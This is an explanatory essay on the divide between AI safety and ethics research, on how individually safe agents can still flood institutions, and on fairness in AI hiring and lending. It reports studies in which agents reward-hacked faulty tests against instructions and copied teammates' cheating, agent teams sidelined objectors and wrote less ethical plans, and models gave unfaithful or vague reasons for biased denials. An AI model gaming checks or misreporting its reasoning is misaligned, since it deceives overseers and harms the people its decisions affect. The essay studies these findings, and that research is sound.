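People who study technical safety and people who study AI ethics often belong to different communities, and two recent studies measured how separate they are. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and examined who had written papers with whom. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

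The overall figure of 83.1% leaves out many people. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% had matched keywords from both fields, so Roytburg and Miller label them "mixed" and do not count them as specialists in either. The overall figure fits the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) exactly if it ignores collaborations with mixed authors. For every tie between a safety specialist and an ethics specialist, the separate figures imply about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 ties stay within a field. Specialists do collaborate within their own field more than chance would predict, since random pairing would keep only about half of their ties within a field.

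Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one field to the other. But the figure was still 52.9% when they assigned the field labels at random, so much of this dependence on a few people seems to come from how co-authorship works in general.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what researchers write about instead of whom they write with. Their 3,555 papers, which go up to July 2025, are about half from the two main conferences on AI ethics and half from safety research, including work that 35 laboratories and individuals posted online. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field and how far it combines the concerns of both. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", with low scores on both. The other 163 papers fell into three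 groups:

- 72 combine the two fields' concerns without discussing their disagreements ("compartmentalized coexistence").
- 59 do both ("critical bridging").
- 32 engage with the other field mainly to reject its approach ("radical confrontation"). Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do this.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the scores can't establish that, because a paper on making image recognition robust to noise may have no reason to discuss ethics. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' scores first agreed with the model's at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination, then at 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements. Still, 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never refer to the other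 field, even though both study poor benchmarks, unexplained decisions and weak governance. Only six of the 163 papers discuss whether AI systems that are safe individually are also safe together.

Researchers describe themselves as less divided. In a survey by Bo and colleagues, 77 of 93 respondents identified with more than one research area, though technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than others did. They recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so their respondents are probably more open to the other field than most researchers are.

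Research on technical safety and research on social impact have overlapped on agents for some time. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) brought the subject to one of the two ethics conferences with *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They describe a system as more agentic the less it needs instructions on how to reach a goal, the more directly it acts on the world, the more it behaves as if it had an objective, and the further ahead it plans. They argue that such systems can do harm without any bug, for example by concentrating power in a few hands. They also argue that calling a system an agent does not relieve anyone of responsibility for it.

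### Where experts placed societal effects in 2026

In May 2026, researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. A similar meeting in 2025 had divided the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them in use. The 2026 participants added societal resilience as a fourth area because a growing number of incidents were occurring despite prevention. Most of this area concerns tracking how AI spreads, responding to incidents and identifying agents online, but it also includes designing markets and institutions that keep people from gradually losing influence to AI.

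The participants placed effects on work, inequality and market concentration under risk assessment, for researchers to measure. They left policy research out of their scope, but agreed that technical solutions would fall far short without good policy. Under these priorities, safety researchers would count the jobs the recruiters lost, and others would decide how to respond.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, put technical and societal risks on a single scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each one, they estimated the probability of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.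 They gave one estimate for business as usual and another for a world in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk of catastrophe from | Business as usual | With precautions | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
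| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Five risks stayed above 10% even with precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. These estimates count against the assumption that catastrophic risks are mainly technical, but they may be too high, because experts who volunteer for such a study may worry more than most. The threshold also makes some risks hard to compare. A loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, yet it is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so a catastrophe of unemployment could be much milder than one that kills a million people.

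Saeri and colleagues conclude that safeguards in AI models cannot resolve the structural risks, which they leave to competition policy, labour protections and other kinds of governance. That may be right, but the experts' estimates give it little support. The experts expected precautions to reduce the risk from centralised power by nearly as large a proportion as the risk from dangerous capabilities, and the risk from competition by a larger one. Those precautions included action by both companies and governments, so the estimates can't show how much technical measures alone would achieve.

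The experts considered users and other affected people the most vulnerable. They assigned high responsibility for nearly all of the 24 risks to both governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, so they generally did not think developers could leave societal risks to others.

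## The argument that safe agents do not guarantee a safe society

Several writers argue that developers could make every AI agent safe and that society could still come to serious harm through the way people use agents. The argument has four steps:

1. Technical safety establishes properties of systems, for example that an agent follows instructions and stays within its authority.
2. Some harms depend on facts outside the systems, such as how many people use them, who those people are and how institutions respond.
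3. The same agents can therefore be harmless in one society and harmful in another.
4. So no property of the agents alone is sufficient to prevent these harms.

Traffic is a familiar example. A car with perfect brakes takes up as much road as any other car, so no one can predict a traffic jam by inspecting cars one at a time.

The conclusion seems not to apply to two kinds of agent. One refuses every request, which makes it harmless in any society, but nobody would use it. The other adapts to its surroundings, for instance by filing nothing when a public office is overloaded. That could prevent the harm, but the agent would need information from the office and would sometimes have to refuse a lawful request from its principal. The argument is strongest for useful agents that do what their principals ask, which is the kind assumed here.

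Technical safety still matters. A city whose cars have bad brakes gets crashes as well as traffic jams, and an agent that writes to the government in strangers' names does more damage than one that writes only for its principal. Engineers can also help without changing the agents. For example, an office could set a technical limit on how much each person submits through its website.

### How institutions hear from people and answer them

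The best-known version of the argument concerns democratic institutions. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risks it describes "persist even if the alignment problem is solved". A developer can correct a model that produces a toxic message. But if people use models to write a million polite and lawful messages to one agency, the agency may be unable to cope, even though no message contains anything to correct.

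A longer draft from March 2026, retitled *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, treats an institution as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, people tell the institution what they want, for example by voting, suing or commenting on a proposed rule. In the processing stage, officials, judges or legislators weigh this input and decide. In the feedback stage, they publish the decision and the reasons, so that people can challenge it and decide what to ask for next. The loop fails if the input stops influencing decisions, or if people can't understand the reasons well enough to object.

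The draft describes seven ways AI could damage this loop. It also considers how each relates to alignment, more cautiously than the February version did.

| Problem | What happens | Would better alignment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Congested bureaucracy | People submit more than staff can read | No |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content spreads faster than anyone can check it | Only at the margin |
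| Power concentration | Institutions depend less on citizens' work and cooperation | No |
| Belief homogenisation | People who use similar models come to frame issues in similar ways | Partly, but current methods contribute to the problem |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants harden what their users already think | Partly, but current methods contribute to the problem |
| Normative centralisation | A government that buys a model also gets its developer's values | Current methods contribute to the problem |
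| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct why a system made a decision | Partly, by making its explanations more trustworthy |

Only the top three problems are independent of alignment in the draft's terms, so they support the argument most directly. For the others, a critic could reply that developers have not yet aligned their models well enough. That reply is least convincing for normative centralisation, which can occur even when a model follows its developer's values exactly.

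Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran no experiments and draw mostly on political science and earlier studies of AI. They recommend simulations to find out, among other things, how many submissions a comment system can receive before officials can no longer pick out the useful ones.

### Ten comments each

An example with invented numbers illustrates the congestion problem. An agency invites comments on a proposed rule about night-time deliveries, and its staff can read 30,000 comments during the consultation. Ten thousand people ask their agents to take part, and each agent files ten comments. Every comment is lawful, truthful and accurate about its principal's views. The agency receives 100,000 comments, so if staff choose at random which to read, each comment has a 30% chance of being read.

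Filing ten comments is still sensible for each person. When everyone else files ten, a person who files one has a 30% chance that staff read it, while a person who files ten has a chance of 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, that staff read at least one.

Everyone would do at least as well if each person filed three. The agency would receive 30,000 comments and read them all, so each person would have three read. When everyone files ten, each person still has three read on average, but about 280 people have none read. An agreement to file three would be hard to keep, because a person who broke it and filed ten would have nearly all ten read, and everyone else would have almost as many read as before. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a congestion game, a situation in which people share a limited resource and each one's use leaves less for the rest.

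People could always have filed ten comments, but few would have spent several evenings writing them. Agents remove that work. People who write one comment by hand lose the most, because the chance that someone reads it falls from 100% to 30%. One of them may be the only person who noticed a mistake in the draft rule.

Whether any of this happens depends on the society around the agents. The agents are identical in every row below.

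| Circumstances | Comments received | Share that staff can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people use agents | 10,000 | All |
| 10,000 people use agents | 100,000 | 30% |
| 10,000 people use agents, and the agency has enough staff to read 100,000 comments | 100,000 | All |
| 10,000 people use agents, and the agency accepts three comments from each person | 30,000 | All |

American agencies are unlikely to choose comments at random, and the law gives people less reason to file repeatedly than the example assumes. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that under federal rulemaking law, the substance of each distinct argument matters, and agencies do not have to consider how many comments they receive. Both used to read public comments as federal officials, and they add that consultations rarely attract 100,000 comments.

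But large numbers attract publicity. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that journalists credited a proposed rule on federal grants with 500,000 comments when it had received about 164,000. The government's website had let anyone state how many people a comment represented, up to 999,999, and added that number to the public total. In a test, Marcum and Haddad raised one total from 310 to more than a million.

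### What automatic triage would repair

The agency could use AI to sort the comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes grouping them by the issues they raise, so that officials answer each substantive objection once. Form letters would count as a sign of public interest but not as independent technical evidence. If the 100,000 invented comments make 400 different points, staff could read several comments on each point and finish early. The comment about the mistake in the draft would form its own group, so staff would be more likely to see it than if they picked comments at random.

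This would relieve much of the congestion, but sorting can go wrong. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that a triage system becomes a filter whose errors determine who gets heard. If the software misclassifies the unusual comment as another noise complaint, staff may never see it, and its writer may never find out.

Sorting also removes the benefit of repetition, so an agent can serve its principal better by making ten different points than by making one point ten times. The agency might then receive several thousand points instead of 400, and it would have to consider each one that had some substance.

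Sorting also wouldn't restore what officials could once infer about a writer from a long, careful comment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a consultation with strict identity checks, in which every comment comes from a real person. The agency can count the people, but it can no longer treat good prose as a sign that someone knows the subject or cares about it. Software that tries to reject AI-written comments wouldn't solve this, because light editing can defeat it. The software may also reject comments from people who wrote their own or who needed help to write at all.

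An agency could change the form of participation instead. On some platforms, people vote on short statements rather than submitting their own text, which leaves less opportunity for flooding. An agency could also invite a random sample of citizens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how Taiwan did this in 2024, when fake advertisements were impersonating public figures. It brought 447 randomly selected people together in 44 online rooms and used AI to combine their proposals. The resulting law passed with support from several parties, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year. Software made the process faster, but restricting who could take part protected it from flooding.

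### Evidence of flooding

Public offices already report something like the invented case. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for surges in the number or complexity of requests that strained a public service. They included a case only if AI could plausibly have caused the surge, demand had changed in a way that fit that explanation, and an official or another reputable source blamed AI. Of the 2,288 services they considered, 84 met these conditions, and officials blamed AI in 58 of those. For example, some German social courts attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI.

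The study can't show how much of any surge AI caused, because Schmitz and colleagues selected cases in which someone had already blamed AI. In nearly all of these cases, people had a language model write the text and then submitted it themselves. Agents that complete the whole process could make filing even easier.

More requests are not always a harm. Some people who now apply for a benefit were always entitled to it but had given up on the forms. Similarly, a court with a longer queue may have more valid claims as well as more bad ones, and if so, the case for hiring judges is as good as the case for discouraging claimants.

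Schmitz and colleagues judge from past experience that governments can probably stop most floods of requests. Governments can reduce demand with fees, limits or in-person appointments, or increase capacity with more staff, better software or simpler procedures. Reducing demand is much faster, but a fee that deters careless applicants also deters poor ones. The same flood could therefore do little harm in a prepared country but shut people out in an unprepared one.

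### Why alignment does not compose

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues more generally that alignment does not compose. A property composes if a whole has it whenever all of its parts do. Being wooden composes, since a fence made only of wooden posts is wooden, but being light does not, since enough light posts make a heavy fence. On Großmann's account, agents that each meet an agreed standard can likewise form a group that does not. Even a group that meets the standard can do harm once it interacts with people and institutions.

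Großmann describes several mechanisms besides flooding. One is feedback, which can occur when a model sends more police to a district. They observe more crime there, and the model uses the new records to send still more police. This can happen even when the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Another mechanism is a threshold. A small group of hackers might give up on an unfamiliar computer system, but succeed after an AI system helps them with several tasks that are each permissible, such as explaining how the software works.

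Engineers can do more about some of these mechanisms than others. Ensign and colleagues, who modelled the policing loop in 2018, also showed how to stop it by adjusting the data the model receives. A developer who knows about a loop can sometimes remove it, but finding it requires studying police deployment as well as the model. The hackers are harder to deal with, because a developer who refused to explain software to them would probably also refuse many honest users.

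### Teams that behave worse than their members

Großmann also cites *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared a single agent with teams of agents built from the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks, the agent or team acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on American enforcement cases, giving each client a legitimate goal and a tempting illegal way to reach it. One client, for example, was a bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. In two more tasks, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to choose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

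A language model scored the consultancy proposals from 0 to 1 on business value and on ethics, using Anthropic's published principles for its models as the ethical standard. The teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics. Single agents refused some tasks and received perfect ethics scores for those refusals, but excluding the refusals still left about 78% of the ethics gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also rated the single agents higher on ethics, 0.72 to 0.38.

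The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers divided the work, and an agent that only had to prepare financial projections did not consider whether the plan was lawful or fair. When some agents objected, others ignored them and stopped emailing them. In the software teams, reviewers approved colleagues' code after running the existing tests, without asking whether the plan made sense.

The results varied by model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap in most tasks with two GPT models, one of which had low ethics scores even when it worked alone. So alignment can carry over from an agent to a team, but developers can't assume it will.

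### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how agents influence one another. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could report the fault, submit correct code that failed the test, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code designed to pass the test.

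In the main experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still went on to cheat.

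Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat and 64 to be honest. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, 30% of the other agents were cheating, or 12% if the honest agents posted warnings. The cheating did not last, since none of the 3,055 agents tested on a second problem cheated.

Neither study tests the argument directly, because neither began with perfectly aligned agents. Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule, and some did so without any bad example. A perfectly aligned agent would have followed the rule whatever its teammates did, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in all 84 trials where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Shen and colleagues' agents also wrote some proposals that scored poorly on ethics when working alone. Großmann acknowledges this limit. The studies do establish that a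 developer can't learn how agents behave in groups by testing them one at a time. The flood of comments supports the argument better, because every agent in it does what it should.

### Aligning groups and avoiding side effects

If testing single agents is not enough, developers could try to align groups as well. Vaid's results are encouraging. With one cheater in a team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings.

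Developers could also agree that their agents will file no more than three comments per person, which would solve the problem in the invented case. Großmann considers collective alignment an important extension, but argues that it moves the problem to the next level, where the group of agents interacts with people and institutions. The three-comment rule has this difficulty because companies would decide how much citizens may say to their government, and anyone with an unrestricted agent would benefit from everyone else's restraint. The agency could instead set the same limit after a public debate and apply it to all comments.

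Another proposal is to train agents to avoid side effects. Großmann discusses a method by Krakovna and colleagues (2020) that rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible, which gives it a reason not to break things someone may need later. Großmann thinks this can work in controlled settings but is much harder in society.

The comment case suggests why. If one agent withheld all ten of its comments, the chance that staff read any other comment would rise only from 30% to 30.003%, so an agent that considered only its own effects would find almost no harm to avoid. To see the harm, it would have to consider what would happen if every agent filed ten comments. If it then filed one comment while the others filed ten, the chance that staff read anything from its principal would fall from 97% to 30%. A principal who noticed this would have good reason to choose a less considerate agent.

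### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study, regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects depend on the people and institutions that use it. They agree with much of the argument. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their view differs from the argument only in doubting that institutions will fail, since institutions have adapted to new technologies before.

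The comment website is a small example of such adaptation. Marcum and Haddad publicised the inflated totals in July 2026, and on September 4 the government removed the question that had made them possible. Nobody outside the government knows whether the publicity was the reason.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions had decades to adjust to the printing press but may have only years to adjust to AI. They also fear that AI will weaken these institutions. Großmann adds that the ways institutions respond to new incentives can create new risks. For example, a court might adapt by introducing a fee, which would shut out people who can't pay it. So far, the evidence from Schmitz and colleagues supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments can cope, but it also supports their critics' doubts about whether the quickest methods will be fair.

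### Safety as the prevention of catastrophe

Some people would reply that AI safety was only ever meant to prevent catastrophes, so safety research can't be faulted if courts still have long queues. Fearnley and Habli give this reply some support in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that discussions of AI have expanded "safety" beyond its meaning in safety science to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm.

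Großmann answers that nobody can identify all catastrophic risks in advance, because small changes can combine and cross thresholds. That is true, but the same reasoning would justify worrying about almost anything. A simpler answer is that technical safety has never been only about catastrophe, since one example in the 2016 agenda was a robot that knocks over a vase. Anyone who does reserve the word "safety" for preventing catastrophes has already accepted that safe agents can leave other serious harms in place.

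One could instead define safety broadly enough to cover those harms too, as Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) do in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. Their definition, like that of system safety, covers the whole arrangement in which people use a model, including whether an organisation can still notice and correct mistakes. A society that was safe in this sense would be less vulnerable to flooding, but no developer could establish that a society was safe by testing an agent, because its safety would depend partly on whether courts hire enough judges.

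## Whether an agent's decisions can be made fair by design

Developers can test how an agent treats the people it makes decisions about, even though they can't test a whole society. Suppose a single hiring agent chooses which applicants to interview, and the applicants have no agents of their own. Its developer can run it on thousands of applications and compare the results for men and women, or for Black and white applicants. To say whether the agent passes, the developer also needs a definition of "fair," and people use the word in at least three senses.

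- Equal error rates: the agent makes mistakes equally often in every group. Qualified applicants have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to, and so do unqualified applicants.
- Equal meaning of a score: a score or decision is equally good evidence about people in every group. If 80% of the men the agent selects are qualified, so are 80% of the women.
- Fair procedure: the agent judges people on relevant facts, and rejected applicants can learn the reasons and appeal to someone who can change the decision.

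A developer can check error rates and what a score means by comparing groups. Such comparisons aren't enough to judge how an agent handles reasons and appeals, because an agent that gave nobody a reason would treat all groups equally, and every rejected applicant could still object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls such objections non-comparative and notes that some people would consider them matters of justice instead of fairness.

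### Why two kinds of equality conflict

The conflict between equal error rates and equal meaning became famous through COMPAS, software that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Those figures were correct, but so were the ones Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, gave in reply. They showed that Black and white defendants labelled high risk reoffended at similar rates, so Northpointe argued that the label meant the same for both groups.

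For example, an employer might have 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 qualified in Group A and 20 in Group B. The groups' base rates, the shares of applicants who are qualified, are 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Qualified applicants the agent selects | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants the agent selects | 10 | 4 |
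| Share of qualified applicants it selects | 80% | 80% |
| Share of its selections who are qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants it selects (false positive rate) | 20% | 5% |

The agent is equally good at finding qualified people in both groups, and the people it selects from each group are equally likely to be qualified. But an unqualified member of Group A is four times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified member of Group B. This is because the agent selects fewer people from Group B, so it makes fewer wrong selections there, and Group B has more unqualified applicants.

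Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that connects these quantities. With *p* for the base rate, *V* for the share of selections who are qualified and *T* for the share of qualified applicants selected, it is:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × *T*

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for Group B. If *V* and *T* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a label that meant the same for both groups was bound to produce unequal error rates.

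The developer could equalise the false positive rates anyway. Raising Group B's rate to 20% would mean selecting 16 unqualified people alongside the 16 qualified ones. Only half of Group B's selections would then be qualified, and employers might learn to discount them. Alternatively, the developer could lower Group A's rate to 5%, which allows an average of 2.5 unqualified selections. To keep 80% of its selections qualified, the agent could then select only 10 of Group A's 50 qualified applicants, so their chance of an interview would fall from 80% to 20%.

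An agent that never selected an unqualified person would avoid this problem, because its false positive rate would be zero in both groups. But if it selected only 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, the people it rejected from Group A would still be more likely to be qualified than those it rejected from Group B (10 of 60, or 17%, compared with 4 of 84, or 5%).

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a more general theorem that also covers this case. It applies to any method of scoring people and sets three conditions. A given score must indicate the same chance of being qualified in both groups, qualified people must have the same average score in both, and unqualified people must have the same average score in both. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions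 are perfect.

A reliable agent can follow every instruction and still be unable to predict perfectly who will be good at a job next year. Replacing it with a human manager wouldn't help, because the theorem applies however someone arrives at the scores.

### What the theorem leaves open

Someone has to choose which equality matters most, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one. A sensible choice depends on what the decision does to people. A false positive from COMPAS could help keep a harmless person in jail, whereas a false positive from the hiring agent gives an unqualified person an interview. So an employer could reasonably care most about giving qualified people equal chances, while a court cares more about false positives.

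Philosophers disagree about whether there is one right measure. Some hold that only equal meaning is necessary for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, objects that in hiring without algorithms, we don't think unequal meaning makes a process unfairly biased. The law may favour yet another measure. The agent in the example selects 50 people from Group A and 20 from Group B, and 20 is 40% of 50, far below the 80% guideline for American employers.

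The economist Maximilian Kasy argues in *The Political Economy of AI* (2024) that these choices belong to the public, because an AI system maximises a single measurable objective while the people it affects have different and conflicting ones.

The theorem rules out three equalities holding together, but an agent can still be fair if fairness requires only one of them. The conflict can also be small. With base rates of 50% and 48%, the agent's false positive rates would be 20% and 18.5%, a difference few people would object to.

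Testing is still useful despite the theorem, because an agent can be unfair in ways that no trade-off justifies. For example, it might reject an application that it would have accepted under another name. Unequal base rates never make this unavoidable, and most recent studies of bias look for it.

### The same application under another name

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them matched applications with different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated this test on 14 language models, the kind of model that current agents run on. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles for real American entry-level jobs, answering yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved candidates with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than identical candidates with typically Black names. Every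 later model either had no significant racial gap or favoured candidates with Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

The test suggesting that developers are solving this problem was a simple one, in which the models saw little about each job beyond the company, title and place. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that extra detail can bring bias back. In a simple test, telling several models not to discriminate brought the gaps in interview rates close to zero. When the researchers added the employer's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates and women.

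The direction of bias also depends on the decision. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black names more than any other model did in Gao and colleagues' test. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on mortgage applications and found that it disadvantaged minority neighbourhoods.

Agarwal and colleagues gave four small open models 8,373 real applications that lenders had denied, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each model saw every application twice, once as the lender recorded it and once with the area's figures replaced by those of a mostly white area in the same city region with a similar relative income. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. For applications from Hispanic areas of New York State, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones. Two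 of the other models also showed frequent, though smaller, gaps in the same direction.

Even within hiring, one output can favour women while another favours men. Most of the later models in Gao and colleagues' test chose women for interviews slightly more often. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and the estimates for the male versions averaged 0.98% to 2.82% higher. Part of that gap came from wording, because the researchers had described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". When they used identical wording in a smaller test, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four acting as a senior expert.

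A developer can't certify a model as unbiased once and sell it for every purpose. Testing has to cover the particular decision the model will be used for, with realistic details.

### Which corrections worked

The easiest correction is to tell the model to be fair. Others hide information from it or change how it processes that information. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared a fairness instruction with removing names, using five models and 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Before either correction, female names raised scores by an average of 0.16 points on a ten-point scale.

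| Correction | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore name and gender | Hoffstedde and colleagues | No meaningful reduction in bias |
| Remove the name | Hoffstedde and colleagues | Nearly all the bias disappeared, but GPT-4o's safety filter led to a 42% refusal rate |
| Tell Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood | Agarwal and colleagues | The average gap in denials fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points |
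| Tell Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fair-lending examiner | Agarwal and colleagues | The average gap rose from 12.0 to 14.1 points |
| Change the model's internal representation of race and gender | Karvonen and Marks | Gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5 |

The most successful method, by Karvonen and Marks, works inside the model. A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers. The researchers gave the model texts about Black and white people, averaged the numbers for each group, and treated the difference between the averages as a direction that stands for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. As the model read a résumé, their software moved its numbers to the midpoint between the two groups' averages along each direction. If texts about Black people averaged 3 on the race direction and texts about white people averaged 1, every candidate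 would get a 2.

This correction also reduced bias when a résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black college, a clue that would remain after names were removed. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks applied the correction only to four open models, since it requires access to a model's internal numbers. An employer that rents a closed model would need the model's developer to apply it.

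A simpler option for mortgage lenders may be to leave out the percentage of the neighbourhood's residents who belong to minorities. The applications given to the models in Agarwal and colleagues' study included this figure. The researchers did not test removing it, and other details of an area might still reveal the makeup of its population.

These corrections aim to make an agent treat matching applications alike, but they do not change how many people in each group are qualified. If the difference between Groups A and B is real, even a perfect correction would leave the choice among fairness measures unresolved.

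### Reasons that an applicant can challenge

Agarwal and colleagues also asked the models to explain each denial using the nine reason codes that American lenders use. Mistral-7B denied applications from minority and white areas at almost the same rate, so an auditor who checked only its decisions would have found little wrong. But when it denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic area of New York State, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the white-area versions. An applicant can't correct or dispute "Other", and Regulation B, an American rule on credit, requires lenders to give specific reasons.

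Telling the models to make fair decisions and obey the law on equal credit made this worse. Out of 60 combinations of model, state and group, the number in which the models gave "Other" significantly more often for minority areas rose from 20 to 35.

A specific reason can also be wrong. A version of Llama trained for finance cited credit history more often for some minority areas, although the applications contained no credit history. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so someone who read only the explanation could not have discovered the bias.

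The mortgage results may not apply to a real bank's system. The models were small, and the applications lacked credit scores and other information that lenders use, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The prompts also used a message format that most of the models had not been trained on, so the instructions may have had less effect than usual.

Still, the findings suggest that rerunning a case would give better evidence for an appeal than the agent's own explanation. If a lender keeps the application and the exact version of the model, a reviewer can run the case again with only the neighbourhood changed. Engineers can make this rerun possible, but the applicant also needs a right to ask for it and a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) similarly say that logs and explanations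 must be faithful to what the system did and connected to actual rights and duties.

Having a person approve each decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that favoured candidates of some races. Participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate. Reviewers might be more sceptical if they heard an applicant's objection first, though the experiment did not test that.

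### Changing the conditions around the decision

The example so far assumes that only 20 members of Group B are qualified. Whether that is itself a fairness problem depends partly on how one defines fairness, and definitions differ between fields. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) reviewed 45 papers from software engineering and 25 from the human sciences, such as law, sociology and communication. All 45 engineering papers treated fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes results, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the system. In 23 of the human-science papers, fairness depended on history, power and structural inequality. By that definition, an algorithm can be unfair even if it satisfies every fairness measure.

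Engineers therefore mostly proposed remedies that change the data or the model. The human-science papers more often proposed bringing affected people and other perspectives into the design, or using the law. Seven argued for "ethical refusal", which means not building some technologies at all, such as surveillance systems.

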